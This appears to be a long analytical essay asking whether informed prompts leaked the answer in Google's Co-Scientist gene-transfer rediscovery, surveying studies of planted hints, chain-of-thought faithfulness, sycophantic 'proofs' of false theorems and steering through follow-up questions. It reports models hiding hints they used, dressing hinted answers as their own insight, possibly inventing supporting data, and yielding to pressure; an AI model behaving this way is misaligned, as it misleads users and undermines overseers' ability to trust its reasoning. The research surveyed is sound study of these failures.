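*AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (Gottweis, Penades and colleagues, 2025) gives the question as "How could capsid-forming phage-inducible chromosomal islands (cf-PICIs) spread across bacterial species?" The question contains several possible hints, but most are weak.

"Capsid-forming" highlights that these islands make a head, so anyone who knows how a phage is built will wonder about the tail. But it is the family's published name, and a specialist unaware of the new result would have used it too. "Phage-inducible" ties the islands to phages, but it evidently didn't steer the system away from other ways of moving DNA, since one of the suggestions was conjugation.

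The word "spread" implies that the islands move from species to species. An outsider might first ask whether the species had all inherited their islands from a common ancestor. The *Nature* paper paraphrases the task with a more neutral verb, as the question of how cf-PICIs "exist" across species. But the assumption of movement is mild, because biologists already knew that PICIs were mobile elements.

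The phrase "across bacterial species" is more helpful than it looks, because a phage biologist would take a question about which species something can enter to be about tails. In Penadés's own reconstruction of the reasoning, the islands are in many species and need a tail to get into a species, so they must be using different tails. He expected everyone who read the paper to find this obvious, and was annoyed with himself for not having seen it.

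The 2023 paper probably helped the system more than any word in the question did. It reported that these islands take their tails from phages, which left the system with roughly one inference to make. But someone who knew the field well and didn't know the answer would have supplied the same paper, because it is the main publication on this family of islands. Its inclusion is therefore not evidence that the answer leaked into the prompt.

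The expert's knowledge is more likely to have affected what the prompt left out. If Penadés had asked for help a few years earlier, when the experiments in *Klebsiella* kept failing, he would probably have described particles that formed normally but could not infect any strain he tried, and asked what was wrong with the strains. A system that accepted this description would have looked for missing receptors on the bacteria's surface. By 2025 he knew that the particles were incomplete and the strains were fine, so he had no reason to mention either.

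The omission was at most a partial hint, though. The system had the 2023 paper, which reflected the old assumption that head and tail meet inside one cell. The prompt kept Co-Scientist from wasting effort on the receiving strains, but still exposed it to the mistaken assumption that had caused the trouble.

### "The hypotheses you listed in your prompt"

Readers of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, raised the problem of hints in February 2025, when the story was in the news. One commenter said experts very commonly make the mistake of unintentionally leading a model to an answer and then being impressed by it.

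Another commenter argued more specifically that the prompt contained a carefully posed question and all the context needed to answer it. The team had released the prompt and the output as supplements to a preprint about the test, and the commenter cited a passage from the output as evidence. According to the passage, many of "the hypotheses you listed in your prompt" pointed towards interactions between heads and tails. Six of these hypotheses were named, including "modular tail adaptation" and the "promiscuous tail hypothesis". The passage also mentioned "our own preliminary data", which supposedly showed that the heads can interact with tails from several types of phage.

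"You" could mean Penadés and Costa or another part of the software. If it meant Penadés and Costa, they had given the system its answer six times, along with some of their results, and the test was worthless. But the prompt may have come from within Co-Scientist, which consists of several programs, or agents, that all run on Google's language model Gemini and send each other text. Gottweis and colleagues explain in *Nature* that one agent generates hypotheses, others review them, rank them in a tournament and rework them, and another looks over the results as a whole. An agent that sums up the leading hypotheses must receive them somehow, most naturally as a list in its prompt.

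We can't tell from the passage alone which prompt it refers to, and Co-Scientist does let scientists suggest their own hypotheses at the start. Still, the second reading is much more likely. The six names sound like slight variations on one idea, which is what a system produces when it keeps generating and reworking hypotheses for two days. A scientist with a single favourite explanation would have little reason to list it under six names. The commenter, who had the prompt, quoted the output as evidence and did not quote any such list from the prompt. And when the team gave the same input to other AI systems, none of them came up with the answer, which would be very strange if the input had listed it six times.

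The reference to "our own preliminary data" is harder to explain away. If the data came from the prompt, then the team's statement that it supplied no unpublished results is false. The system may instead have been referring confusedly to the 2023 paper. Or it may have made the data up, since it writes research proposals, which typically mention encouraging preliminary data. Gottweis and colleagues list such inventions among the weaknesses that Co-Scientist inherits from its underlying model. Invented data would clear the scientists of giving a hint, but it would also mean that the system supported its best hypothesis with nonexistent evidence.

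The 2023 paper contained the fact about tails, but it did not explain how the islands get from one species to another, which still puzzled its authors. A later headline on the site therefore went too far in claiming that the team had fed the system a previous paper "with the answer in it". Penadés told New Scientist that everything had already been published "but in different bits", and that the system had put the bits together.

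### What the other models' failures show

Penadés and Costa respond to the concern that the question gave away the answer by pointing out that they put it to other systems too. Costa mentions ChatGPT and Gemini on its own. None of the answers included the idea that the islands swap between different tails. One answer was that the islands might use a single tail that fits several species. This was sensible, but it would work for any PICI, so it could not explain why this family is special.

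The other models' failures rule out the crudest version of the objection, that the prompt stated the answer so plainly that any capable model would repeat it. But Co-Scientist may still have needed the hints that the prompt did contain, just as someone who solves a crossword clue that defeated nine other people may still have needed the clue to get the word. Measuring the hint in bits requires knowing how often Co-Scientist succeeds with a neutral prompt, whereas these failures are evidence about how often other systems succeed with the expert's prompt.

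Another result from the same comparison weakens the reply. After the team posted its experimental preprint online, it asked the other systems again. Some did not find the preprint. At least one, as Penadés remembers it, found the preprint and still gave the wrong answer. If a model can fail even after finding the solution, its earlier failure is poor evidence of how many hints the prompt contained.

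The comparison was also uneven because Co-Scientist spent two days generating hypotheses, comparing them with one another and revising the best, while an ordinary chatbot gives one reply, usually within minutes. Some of the difference in results may come from the number of attempts, and a fair comparison would let the other models make many attempts and then choose among them. On a separate set of 15 biomedical problems, Gottweis and colleagues found that two rival reasoning models, o3-mini-high and DeepSeek R1, were competitive with Co-Scientist while using far less computing. This finding relies only on Co-Scientist's own automatic scoring, but it suggests that a single failure on a single question might be bad luck.

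Penadés has an explanation for Co-Scientist's success that doesn't involve hints. He thinks he and his colleagues knew too much. Everyone in the field assumed that a particle leaving a cell has both a head and a tail, and that satellites, the group of phage-dependent elements to which PICIs belong, travel by phage. A program without those assumptions could consider other possibilities. This explanation fits the suggestion about conjugation quite well, but it fits the one about tails less well, because the output never challenged the assumption that particles are complete. It also doesn't explain the other models' results. They presumably held the field's assumptions no more firmly than Co-Scientist did, and one of them wrote what Penadés considered a very nice overview of the islands' life cycle before getting the answer wrong.

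### A second question with a known answer

The team also ran a second rediscovery test, on plasmids, which has attracted much less attention. Plasmids are small pieces of DNA that bacteria carry separately from their main chromosome. A plasmid could easily travel inside phages if it had a short sequence that marks DNA for packing into a phage head. Penadés's group wanted to know why plasmids lack such sequences, and had an answer that nobody outside the laboratory knew. They think that plasmids do worse if they move around too much, and that they are less selfish than biologists used to believe.

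Co-Scientist got this one wrong. Penadés thought its hypotheses were very good but relied on the older view that a plasmid is a selfish element that spreads whenever it can. Most published papers take that view, and he suspected that the system gave them too much weight. He then began telling it that it was ignoring another possible relationship between plasmids and their hosts. That hint was much more direct than anything in the question about cf-PICIs.

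This failure counts against a strong version of the objection, that informed questioners always give away their answers. If that were true, the plasmid question should have succeeded too, because the same laboratory was asking the same system about another of its unpublished findings. The most obvious difference is that the published facts about the islands pointed towards the answer once somebody put them together, while those about the plasmids mostly pointed away from it. Penadés called the first test "the perfect system" because all the pieces were there, and said that both Google and his group had been lucky.

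The plasmid result also changes how impressive the first one looks. One success in two attempts is still good for questions this difficult, but two attempts are far too few to give a success rate, and most people have heard only about the success. Penadés told the podcast that some people ask him whether Co-Scientist produces new ideas or merely links old ones, and that so far he thinks it is "more connecting the dots". He was judging its originality, but his remark also bears on the question of hints, because a system can connect published facts without secret information from the questioner if it has the right facts and a reason to combine them. The prompt supplied at least one of those facts, though Co-Scientist can also search the web and might have found the 2023 paper without help.

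### The comparison that nobody ran

The team could have tested fairly easily whether the question gave away the answer, because before February 2025 only people in two laboratories knew it. They could have asked a phage biologist from another university, who knew the 2023 paper but not the new result, to write a question about why cf-PICIs occur in so many species. They could then have run Co-Scientist several times on that question and several times on their own.

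If Co-Scientist had proposed different tails about equally often with both prompts, Penadés and Costa's wording would have made no difference. If it had succeeded only with their version, comparing the two prompts line by line would have shown where to look for the hint. A third version, with the question alone and no 2023 paper, would have shown whether the system could find the most important fact for itself. *ProjectionBench* (Lew, Cao and Buehler, 2026) is a later benchmark built on a similar principle. It gives models information about a scientific problem in stages to see how their hypotheses change.

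Each run took two days of computing, so many repeats might have been expensive. But even five Co-Scientist runs with each version of the prompt would have been a better test of the prompt's effect than the team's comparison, which gave the same prompt to other models.

The experiment is harder to do now. The preprints have been online since February 2025 and *Cell* published both papers later that year, so any recent model may have learned the answer in training, and any model with web access can look it up. Google would have to restore the early version of Co-Scientist, with the Gemini model it used at the time, and block every page published after the test. It would also need a phage biologist who hasn't heard about the tails.

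## What happens when researchers plant, remove or falsify hints?

Researchers often compare how models handle different versions of exam questions and mathematical theorems, though nobody did this with the question about bacterial genes. They can give a model thousands of questions with and without a hint and count how many answers change. Few of these experiments were designed to judge discovery claims, but they do show how readily models use hints and how little of that use is visible in what they write.

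### Accidental cues in test questions

A question can contain a hint that nobody planted. People who write hundreds of test questions fall into habits, such as using the word "not" more often when one particular answer is correct. In *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024) looked for such habits in 19 multiple-choice benchmarks, the standard question sets that developers use to compare models. The benchmarks covered subjects including legal, moral and spatial reasoning.

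For each benchmark they trained a very simple statistical program on some of the questions. It counted single words and pairs of neighbouring words, or in some versions measured how readable the text was, and learned which features went with which answer. It then predicted the answers to questions it had not seen. Such a program can't follow a legal argument or picture where things are in a room, so any success had to come from the wording. Pacchiardi and colleagues scored it with Cohen's kappa:

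kappa = (accuracy − chance accuracy) ÷ (1 − chance accuracy)

Kappa is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect record. If chance accuracy is 50%, a kappa of 0.2 means the program got 60% right, and 0.6 means 80%. The program scored above 0.2 on 9 of the 19 benchmarks. On two of them, about corporate lobbying and spatial reasoning, it scored above 0.6 fairly consistently.

It is harder to tell whether language models use the same cues. Pacchiardi and colleagues compared the scores of 44 language models on the questions that the simple program got right and those it got wrong. Models from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral AI and Writer did somewhat better on the questions the program got right. The evidence was weaker for Anthropic's models, and there was almost none for Google's. The advantage was small, and those questions may simply have been easier. Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that only an experiment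 that changes the cues could show whether the models use them. They cite an earlier experiment by Niven and Kao, who found that the language model BERT was relying on words such as "not". When Niven and Kao altered the questions so that those words pointed to the wrong answer, the models they tested did badly.

Cues of this kind matter less for a single discovery. They work only when the same habit runs through hundreds of questions and the model has learned it from examples. An ecologist who asks one question about one lake doesn't create such a pattern. A model can understand the ecologist's hints from general knowledge, and researchers have studied hints of that kind by planting them.

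### Planted hints that the reasoning leaves out

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If this text recorded everything that influenced the answer, anyone could check a discovery claim by searching the text for the suspected hint.

In a 2025 study called *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, Yanda Chen and other researchers at Anthropic tested whether models' reasoning mentions hints that change their answers. According to *Reasoning for No Reason*, a summary of the study, the researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions, and gave separate copies of the models the same questions with a hint towards a wrong answer. The six kinds of hint included a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A and a message that the model had gained unauthorized access to the answer. When a model chose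 the hinted option only when given the hint, the hint had presumably changed its answer. Another model then checked whether the reasoning in these cases mentioned the hint. Claude's did in 25% of them and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%.

In about 75% of the cases where Claude's answer depended on a hint, its reasoning never mentioned the hint, so a transcript that doesn't mention a hint isn't proof that the hint went unused.

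Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the experiment with 498 questions and 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. On average, the hints moved between 20.2% and 44.6% of a model's answers to the hinted option. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 cases Young examined, but the rate depended heavily on the hint and on the model, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

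| Hint | Cases in which the reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model supposedly chose this option before | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| An answer key appears in the question's metadata | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained the answer without authorization | 79.4% |

An expert's hint in a research prompt is probably most like the professor's opinion, because both come from a credible source.

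DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 74.8% of the time in Young's experiment, compared with 39% in Anthropic's. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his judging was more lenient, and that the model may have changed in the meantime. Judging made a difference within his own experiment, where a second method of scoring the same cases gave an overall rate of 82.6% instead of 69.7%. These rates depend on how the experiment is run as well as on the model, but even at the highest rate, many hints went unacknowledged.

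Most users see only the final answer, which reveals the hint much less often than the reasoning does. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts showed signs of the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. This is a problem for discovery claims because scientists often publish the system's finished report rather than its reasoning.

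### Newer models and more complicated hints

Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. For each model, they chose 60 difficult science questions that it could usually answer correctly, so a switch to a wrong answer was unlikely to be due to ignorance. A simple hint gave a wrong option in a tag next to the question. All eleven models chose that option more often than without the hint. GPT-5.5 stood out for following the hint without mentioning it. The share of questions on which it did so was 38 percentage points higher than the share on which it chose the same option without a hint. For two of the open models, the difference was only 3 points.

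Dhoot and colleagues also tested hints that pointed to the wrong option only through a calculation. For example, a model might have to convert the letters X and D to 23 and 3, add them, divide by four and take the remainder, 2, which stands for option C. With these hints, the rate at which models followed a hint without mentioning it fell close to chance for most models. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed the hints often, but it nearly always wrote out the calculation. The experiment doesn't show whether the other models were unable to work out the hint or were less willing to act on it once they had to work it out in writing.

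Some expert hints resemble the simple tag. A model doesn't have to work out what "methylmercury" means before the word can influence its answer, so the written reasoning could easily omit the word's effect. If a hint helps only after several steps of inference, the model is more likely to write those steps out. They would then look much like ordinary good reasoning, and a reader might not realise they came from a hint.

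Dhoot and colleagues also examined successive training stages of OLMo 3, a model whose developers publish its intermediate versions. After an early stage, the model often derived the correct answer, noticed that it conflicted with the planted answer, and openly switched to the planted one. After a later stage of learning from comparisons between better and worse replies, it followed fewer hints, but when it followed one, it was more likely to find an argument for the hinted option and present the result as its own insight. This is only one family of models, but this behaviour should worry anyone who judges a discovery by how convincing the derivation looks.

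The hints in these experiments were wrong, whereas an expert who knows the answer would hint at the right one. Models seem to mention correct hints even less. Young cites a test by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, given 445 logic puzzles, reported 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) describes a similar pattern. The researchers took questions that models had answered wrongly and added a line in which the user tentatively suggested the correct answer. They looked for cases where the answer became correct and the reasoning didn't mention the suggestion, and rejected only three because the model openly deferred to the user. A likely reason is that a wrong hint conflicts with the model's own working and gives it something to remark on, while a correct hint just helps the working reach the right answer.

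The hint may also influence the answer in a way that no single sentence reveals. *Thought Branches* (2025) describes several possibilities, including one glaring error that a model without the hint would have caught and a slight bias that builds up over many steps. Researchers can look for these effects by restarting the model many times from different points in its reasoning and seeing where the answers begin to shift, which a single transcript can't show.

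*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) reasonably objects to how these studies score models. It argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint, and that searching for the hint's words can mislead, because a text may contain them even if the hint had no effect. This is a good reason not to call every model that doesn't mention the hint deceptive, but it doesn't make transcripts any more useful for detecting answer leakage. If adding the hint changes the answer, the hint mattered, regardless of what the model wrote. And if the model does mention the hint, researchers still have to remove the hint and rerun the model to learn whether it made a difference.

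### What carries over from multiple choice

A multiple-choice hint usually gives the whole answer, so the model only has to repeat a letter, while an expert's hints usually only narrow the possibilities. We therefore can't use the rate at which models switch from option B to option C to estimate how often a hint like the ecologist's beavers would lead to the right explanation.

A hint can also supply much more information about an open scientific puzzle than about a multiple-choice question. Naming the right option gives only 2 bits to a model that would otherwise guess among four, while the puzzle may have thousands of possible explanations. A model may reject a wrong hint on a question it can answer, as these models often did, but it has much less reason to reject a correct hint on a problem it can't solve. Switching rates may well understate how much a truthful hint helps.

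Chance is another complication, because with four options, a model that changes its answer for some unrelated reason will sometimes pick the hinted one. *CRoS* (2026) describes a test that avoids most of this problem with open-ended questions, where a model is very unlikely to give the hinted wrong answer by accident. The test includes only questions that the model answers correctly without the hint.

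The finding that transcripts can omit a hint the model used is the one that applies best to AI discoveries. If models can leave out a hint as blunt as "a professor thinks the answer is A", there is little reason to expect their transcripts to show that a scientist's choice of words steered them.

### Asking for proofs of false theorems

When a hint is true, a model gets the same answer whether it solves the problem or merely follows the hint. A false hint separates the two cases, because a model that follows it gets the wrong answer. Pfungst's false cues to Hans worked the same way. The ecologist could replace the beavers in the prompt with sheep. If the model then explained just as confidently how sheep had put the mercury into the trout, its explanation about beavers would be much less impressive.

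In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) applied this to mathematical proof. They collected problems from 2025 competitions, most of them too recent for the models to have seen in training. A language model with access to the solutions changed each problem into a false but plausible statement, and an International Mathematical Olympiad medallist corrected or discarded the faulty ones, leaving 504 problems. One original problem was to prove that a polynomial has a nonreal root, and the altered version was to prove that it has none.

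Ten models then received the false statements with no warning. GPT-5 did best but still produced a "proof" for 29% of them, compared with 37.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.2% for DeepSeek-V3.1. Another model classified the replies and agreed with human labels on 95% of a sample of 250.

Petrov and colleagues call this behaviour sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with what the user says. Their results suggest that deference is only part of the cause. When DeepSeek-V3.1 was told to check the statement first, its sycophancy rate fell by 34.1 percentage points, so in many cases it could evidently have noticed the error but did not look for it. Difficulty also mattered, because a model that can't solve a problem is less likely to see that the statement is wrong. On problems that required a proof, GPT-5 "proved" 21.5% of the false versions when it could solve the original and 47.7% when it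 could not.

In another experiment, Petrov and colleagues edited the conversation so that the model appeared to have come up with the false theorem itself. The rates rose by as much as 15.6 percentage points, though they should have fallen if the models were simply deferring to the user. The models seem to accept whatever is already in the conversation, regardless of who appears to have written it. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports something similar outside mathematics: when information in the prompt contradicts what DeepSeek-R1 learned in training, the model readily prioritizes the prompt.

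Competition problems are still quite different from research problems. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes BrokenArXiv, a harder version with 87 false statements based on the abstracts of mathematics preprints from February to April 2026. A model passes if it identifies the statement as false or reports that it can't prove it. The same team also gave the models research questions with definite answers, such as a number or a formula.

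| Model | Claimed to prove the false statement | Answered research questions correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.3% | 74.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.3% | 67.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.8% | 66.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.5% | 58.0% |

Claude Opus 4.6 could answer more than half of the research questions, yet it almost never refused to prove a false statement. Skill at mathematics doesn't guarantee that a model will question what it is asked to prove. This problem was less common in GPT-5.5 than in GPT-5.4, which suggests that developers can reduce it quickly, and models released since then may do better.

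These rates limit how much evidence a model's agreement provides. Even if Claude Opus 4.6 claimed a proof of every true statement, it would also claim one for 95.5% of false statements, so its claim would raise the odds that a conjecture is true by a factor of at most 1.05. For GPT-5.5, the factor would be at most about 3.5. A proof that somebody has checked holds however leading the question was. But an expert who gets a persuasive argument for a favourite hypothesis in biology has no comparable check except doing the experiment.

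### Changing the amount of guidance

Researchers can also vary how much help a model gets with the same problem and see when it starts to succeed. In one example from *HintMR* (2026), a small model got stuck on a mathematics problem about a game, repeatedly writing phrases such as "getting stuck here", but reached the correct answer with seven hints.

More help does not always improve the result, though. *Hint Tuning* (2026) describes an experiment that gave a model longer and longer portions of a worked chain of reasoning. The model solved 36–50% of the problems with no hint, depending on the set of problems, and another 23–33% with a few pieces of the reasoning. For only 25–32% of the problems, the model kept succeeding as more pieces were added once it had enough help. For the rest, an extra piece could turn success into failure, apparently because it distracted the model. The most useful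 pieces tended to come early and set the direction, much like the openings of experts' solutions in the experiment with reworded problems.

*PhysGym* (2025) tested whether models could discover the laws of simulated physical systems when given one of four levels of background information, and found similar irregularities. Models solved four problems at levels 1, 2 and 4 but not at level 3. With so few problems, this could be partly luck, but it means one failure with a neutral prompt and one success with an expert's prompt are poor evidence that the hint made the difference.

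*SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, November 2026) describes the experiment closest to laboratory research. Models had to measure how well a plate of unknown material conducts and stores heat, and how quickly it loses heat to the air. The model receives data from one heating experiment, can design four more, and fits the data with a simulator. On the hardest tasks, the model isn't told that the simulator lacks some real physics, such as a glued joint inside the plate. It must report each property with a range that it is 95% sure contains the true value.

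At their default settings, Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models were badly overconfident on these tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did much better, with ranges that contained the truth 94% of the time. Weston and colleagues studied how Astra had done it and then added one of three hints to the prompts of the Claude models:

- general advice on good scientific practice, which helped only Claude Opus 5.5, and only a little
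- a warning that the simulator might be wrong and that the ranges should be wider, which made no difference
- Astra's strategy, which was to find conditions where the simulator is accurate, confirm that it fits, and rely on those data

Weston and colleagues wrote the strategy after seeing what worked, so it was a hint from an informed questioner. It improved the scores of all three Claude models, and did so again on a new set of tasks. The score depends on how narrow the ranges are and how far they miss the truth.

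| Model | Ranges containing the truth, no hint | Score with the strategy hint | Ranges containing the truth, with the hint | Score at maximum reasoning effort, no hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62% | 2.5 times better | up 4 points | 23 times better |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 56% | 1.6 times better | no change | 7.7 times better |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 49% | 1.8 times better | up 7 points | 11 times better |

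The hint, taken directly from a successful solution, brought the estimates closer to the truth, but the models also narrowed their ranges, so they remained overconfident. It helped most when following it took a single action. When the missing physics was that conductivity changes with temperature, for example, Opus and Sonnet only had to heat the sample gently. The hint did not help when the missing physics was a glued joint. The hardest part there was working out where in the plate the temperature drops, which the hint left to the models.

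The last column makes it harder to claim that a model needed its hint. Without the hint, the Claude models improved far more when Weston and colleagues set them to reason for longer, although this took 13 to 31 times as much text. At maximum effort, Opus's ranges contained the truth 93% of the time without the hint, even though it seldom used Astra's gentle heating. It did this mostly by working out which of its data to trust. Someone who compared the two prompts only at the default setting would have concluded that Opus needed to be told the strategy.

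## Can the user's reactions give away the answer during a conversation?

In the experiments on planted hints, the hint was in the prompt before the model began to write. But most people use models in conversation, where someone who knows the answer can start with a neutral question and then give the answer away through their replies, much as Hans's questioners did through their movements.

### A conversation about trout

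Suppose the ecologist opens with the neutral question about mercury in the trout, having resolved not to mention beavers, dams or methylmercury.

The model first suggests pollution, perhaps from an old mine. The ecologist, who has already wasted a year investigating a mine, asks, "Are you sure it's pollution?" The model can infer from this question that its first idea is probably wrong. An outsider would have had no particular reason to doubt the idea and might have checked a map for mines.

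The model then offers three other explanations: the trout are older, they eat more fish, or bacteria are turning more of the mercury into a form that builds up in animals. The user replies, "Interesting, can you say more about the bacteria?" With this question, the user selects one explanation and drops the other two without giving a reason.

When the model describes bacteria in the mud at the bottom of the lake, the ecologist asks, "Would that have to happen in the lake itself?" The question corrects a single step, so the model can keep the bacteria and look for another place to put them.

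Finally, the model suggests that something has flooded the ground upstream, such as a reservoir or a beaver dam. The ecologist is delighted by the mention of a beaver dam and asks for a summary. If the model had mentioned only the reservoir, the ecologist would have asked another question.

Every reaction the ecologist gave depended on knowing the answer, though the ecologist never volunteered a fact about the valley. A reader of this conversation would see a curious person asking sensible questions.

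Encouragement usually gives away more than doubt. Suppose the model has eight explanations that seem equally likely, and the user's reactions are completely reliable. If the user doubts one, seven remain, and the chance of the right one rises from 1 in 8 to 1 in 7, a gain of about 0.2 bits. If the user asks for more about the right one, the model can rule out the other seven, a gain of 3 bits. The difference shrinks as the list gets shorter, and when only two explanations are left, doubting one identifies the other.

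### Stopping at the right answer

A user who only ever writes "try again" can still help by knowing when to stop. If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, then:

chance of at least one right answer in k tries = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each try succeeds with probability p, all k tries fail with probability (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.1 and k = 10, that is about 35%, so a user who recognises the right answer gets it about 65% of the time. This is 6.5 times the success rate of a single try, the same gain as a 2.7-bit hint.

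If a model is right one time in ten, a user who asks ten times but cannot recognise the right answer gains nothing by picking a reply at random, which still succeeds 10% of the time. Taking the most common answer can help only if the model gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that GPT-3.5 solved 76.7% of a set of school mathematics problems with one reply and 88.2% with a majority vote among nine. But a model that is right one time in ten will often repeat one wrong answer more than the right one, so the wrong answer wins the vote.

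A model's guesses within one conversation aren't independent, because it can see which ones the user has rejected. It may keep repeating the same mistake, or work through the possibilities faster than the formula predicts. With four options, three replies of "wrong" can leave only the right one.

### Early experiments on repeated prompting

In 2023 many AI researchers believed that a model could improve its answers by criticising them over several rounds. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, doubted this, and his group tested the idea on problems whose answers ordinary software can check.

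In *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong*, Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) asked GPT-4 to colour the points in 100 small networks so that no two connected points shared a colour. It succeeded on 16 networks on the first try. When it also checked its own colourings and could revise them up to 15 times, it ended with a correct answer for only one network. It had produced correct colourings for 40 networks along the way, but never identified any of them as correct, usually because it reported connections that didn't exist.

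The score rose to about 40% when a reliable checking program did the judging. It made almost no difference whether the program reported every error, only the first one, or just that the answer was wrong. Asking for 15 separate answers without feedback and letting the program pick out any correct one also gave 40%. Most of the improvement therefore came from having more tries and a program that stopped the process when an answer was correct.

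The group later repeated the comparison on more tasks. In the Game of 24, the model combines four numbers to make 24. In Blocksworld, it plans how to rearrange stacks of blocks, and a disguised version of Blocksworld replaces the familiar names. These are the results of Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*:

| Task | One try | GPT-4 judged itself | Checker reported only "wrong" | Checker reported the first error | Checker chose from 15 separate tries |
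|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 38% | 28% |
| Network colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 37% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 87% | 68% |
| Disguised Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 8% | 9% |

Blocksworld is an exception. Telling GPT-4 which step of its plan had failed raised the score from 60% to 87%, so the content of feedback can matter a lot on some tasks.

The formula works for a single problem, but the colouring results show that putting an average success rate into it exaggerates the benefit of trying again. If GPT-4 had had a 16% chance on every network, 15 tries would have succeeded about 93% of the time, far more than the actual 40%. Evidently it could colour some networks but had almost no chance on others, however often it tried.

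A person's hints can matter more than the checker's feedback did in the colouring experiment. The checker pointed out conflicts without suggesting a solution, and repairing one conflict could easily create another, whereas the ecologist's question about the bacteria pointed towards the solution. GPT-4 also readily acted on feedback, even when it was wrong. In the 2023 experiment it changed the colours in 94% of cases, whether the feedback named a real error or a false one. Anyone can steer a model that behaves this way, but it reaches the right answer only if the person steering it knows the answer.

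In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, Kambhampati (2024) compared this situation to Clever Hans, as he had in a 2023 post for Communications of the ACM. He argued that the model only guesses while a person who can tell right answers from wrong ones steers it, perhaps without meaning to. He proposed asking who or what sends the follow-up prompts, who certifies the final answer, and whether the prompts add knowledge about the problem or just urge the model to try again. The ecologist sends the prompts and certifies the answer, and the prompts add knowledge about the problem.

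Kambhampati went further and argued that he had seen no evidence that language models really reason. This claim is much less plausible now that models correctly answer most of the research questions that testers draw from new mathematics preprints. His point about steering doesn't depend on whether models reason, because a user can also steer a model that reasons well.

### The answer key behind self-correction

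Huang and colleagues found the same problem in published research. Several earlier studies had reported that models could correct their own reasoning, but the software in those studies used an answer key to decide when to stop. If the model's first answer was right, the software stopped before the model could change it to a wrong one. Huang and colleagues repeated the procedure with and without the answer key, allowing up to two rounds of correction.

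| Model and test | First answer | After correction, with the answer key | After two rounds, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |

The model never saw the answer key. The software used the key only to decide whether to ask for another attempt, and this was enough to turn a loss into a gain. A user who knows the answer and writes "Are you sure?" only after wrong answers has the same effect.

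In another supposed success, the improvement came from an instruction in the follow-up prompt that the model should have had from the start. Models had to write a text using 20 to 30 given words, but the opening prompt didn't make clear that they had to use all of them. The correction prompt asked about missing words. When Huang and colleagues reran this, correction raised the share of words used from 53.0% to 61.1%. When they put the requirement in the opening prompt, the first attempt used 81.8% of the words, and correction lowered that to 75.1%.

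### How newer models respond to doubt

Some of these findings are out of date, because reasoning models check and revise their work before they reply and so depend much less on someone else to find their mistakes. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) describes an experiment that planted errors in models' own reasoning. All the models recovered from some of them without any feedback, and DeepSeek-R1 was the only one whose performance didn't suffer noticeably. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports that extra rounds of self-correction added little for DeepSeek-V3, perhaps because the model already corrected itself along the way.

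Doubt from a user who doesn't know the answer may also be more useful than it used to be. In the tests in *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025), every model gave up right answers less readily than wrong ones. *Room to Reconsider* (November 2026) found that when models had room in their reply to reason after a challenge, they corrected mistakes more often than they abandoned right answers. When they had to stop early, training or prompting that reduced either behavior also reduced the other.

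Challenging a model's answer without suggesting another doesn't seem to help with every kind of question. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that on short factual questions, an empty challenge made models abandon right answers but didn't lead them to correct wrong ones. Almost all of the user's influence came from naming an answer. This is likely because factual questions leave little to work out, so thinking again doesn't help a model that doesn't know the fact.

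Models still change their answers under pressure. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), asking "Are you sure?" changed 4–11% of answers, and a firm but false objection changed 15–34%. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 abandoned a right answer for a wrong one in 18% of trials. According to *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026), the most common failure in models that reason well is that their written reasoning stays correct but the final answer changes to suit the user. These experiments used misleading users, but the same tendency helps an informed user, who objects only when the answer is wrong.

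Even with detailed feedback, a user who knows the answers may not be able to lead a model to every one. *Feedback Friction* (2025) describes an experiment in which one model, with access to nearly complete solutions, wrote targeted feedback for another. The second model improved but levelled off below the score it should have reached, and poor feedback explained only a minority of the remaining errors.

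The calculation of how much a user helps by choosing when to stop still holds, because it depends on what the user can recognise. This help matters less for a stronger model. If a model finds the answer half the time on its own, unlimited retries can at most double its success rate, which is equivalent to 1 bit of information.

### Checkers that don't know the answer

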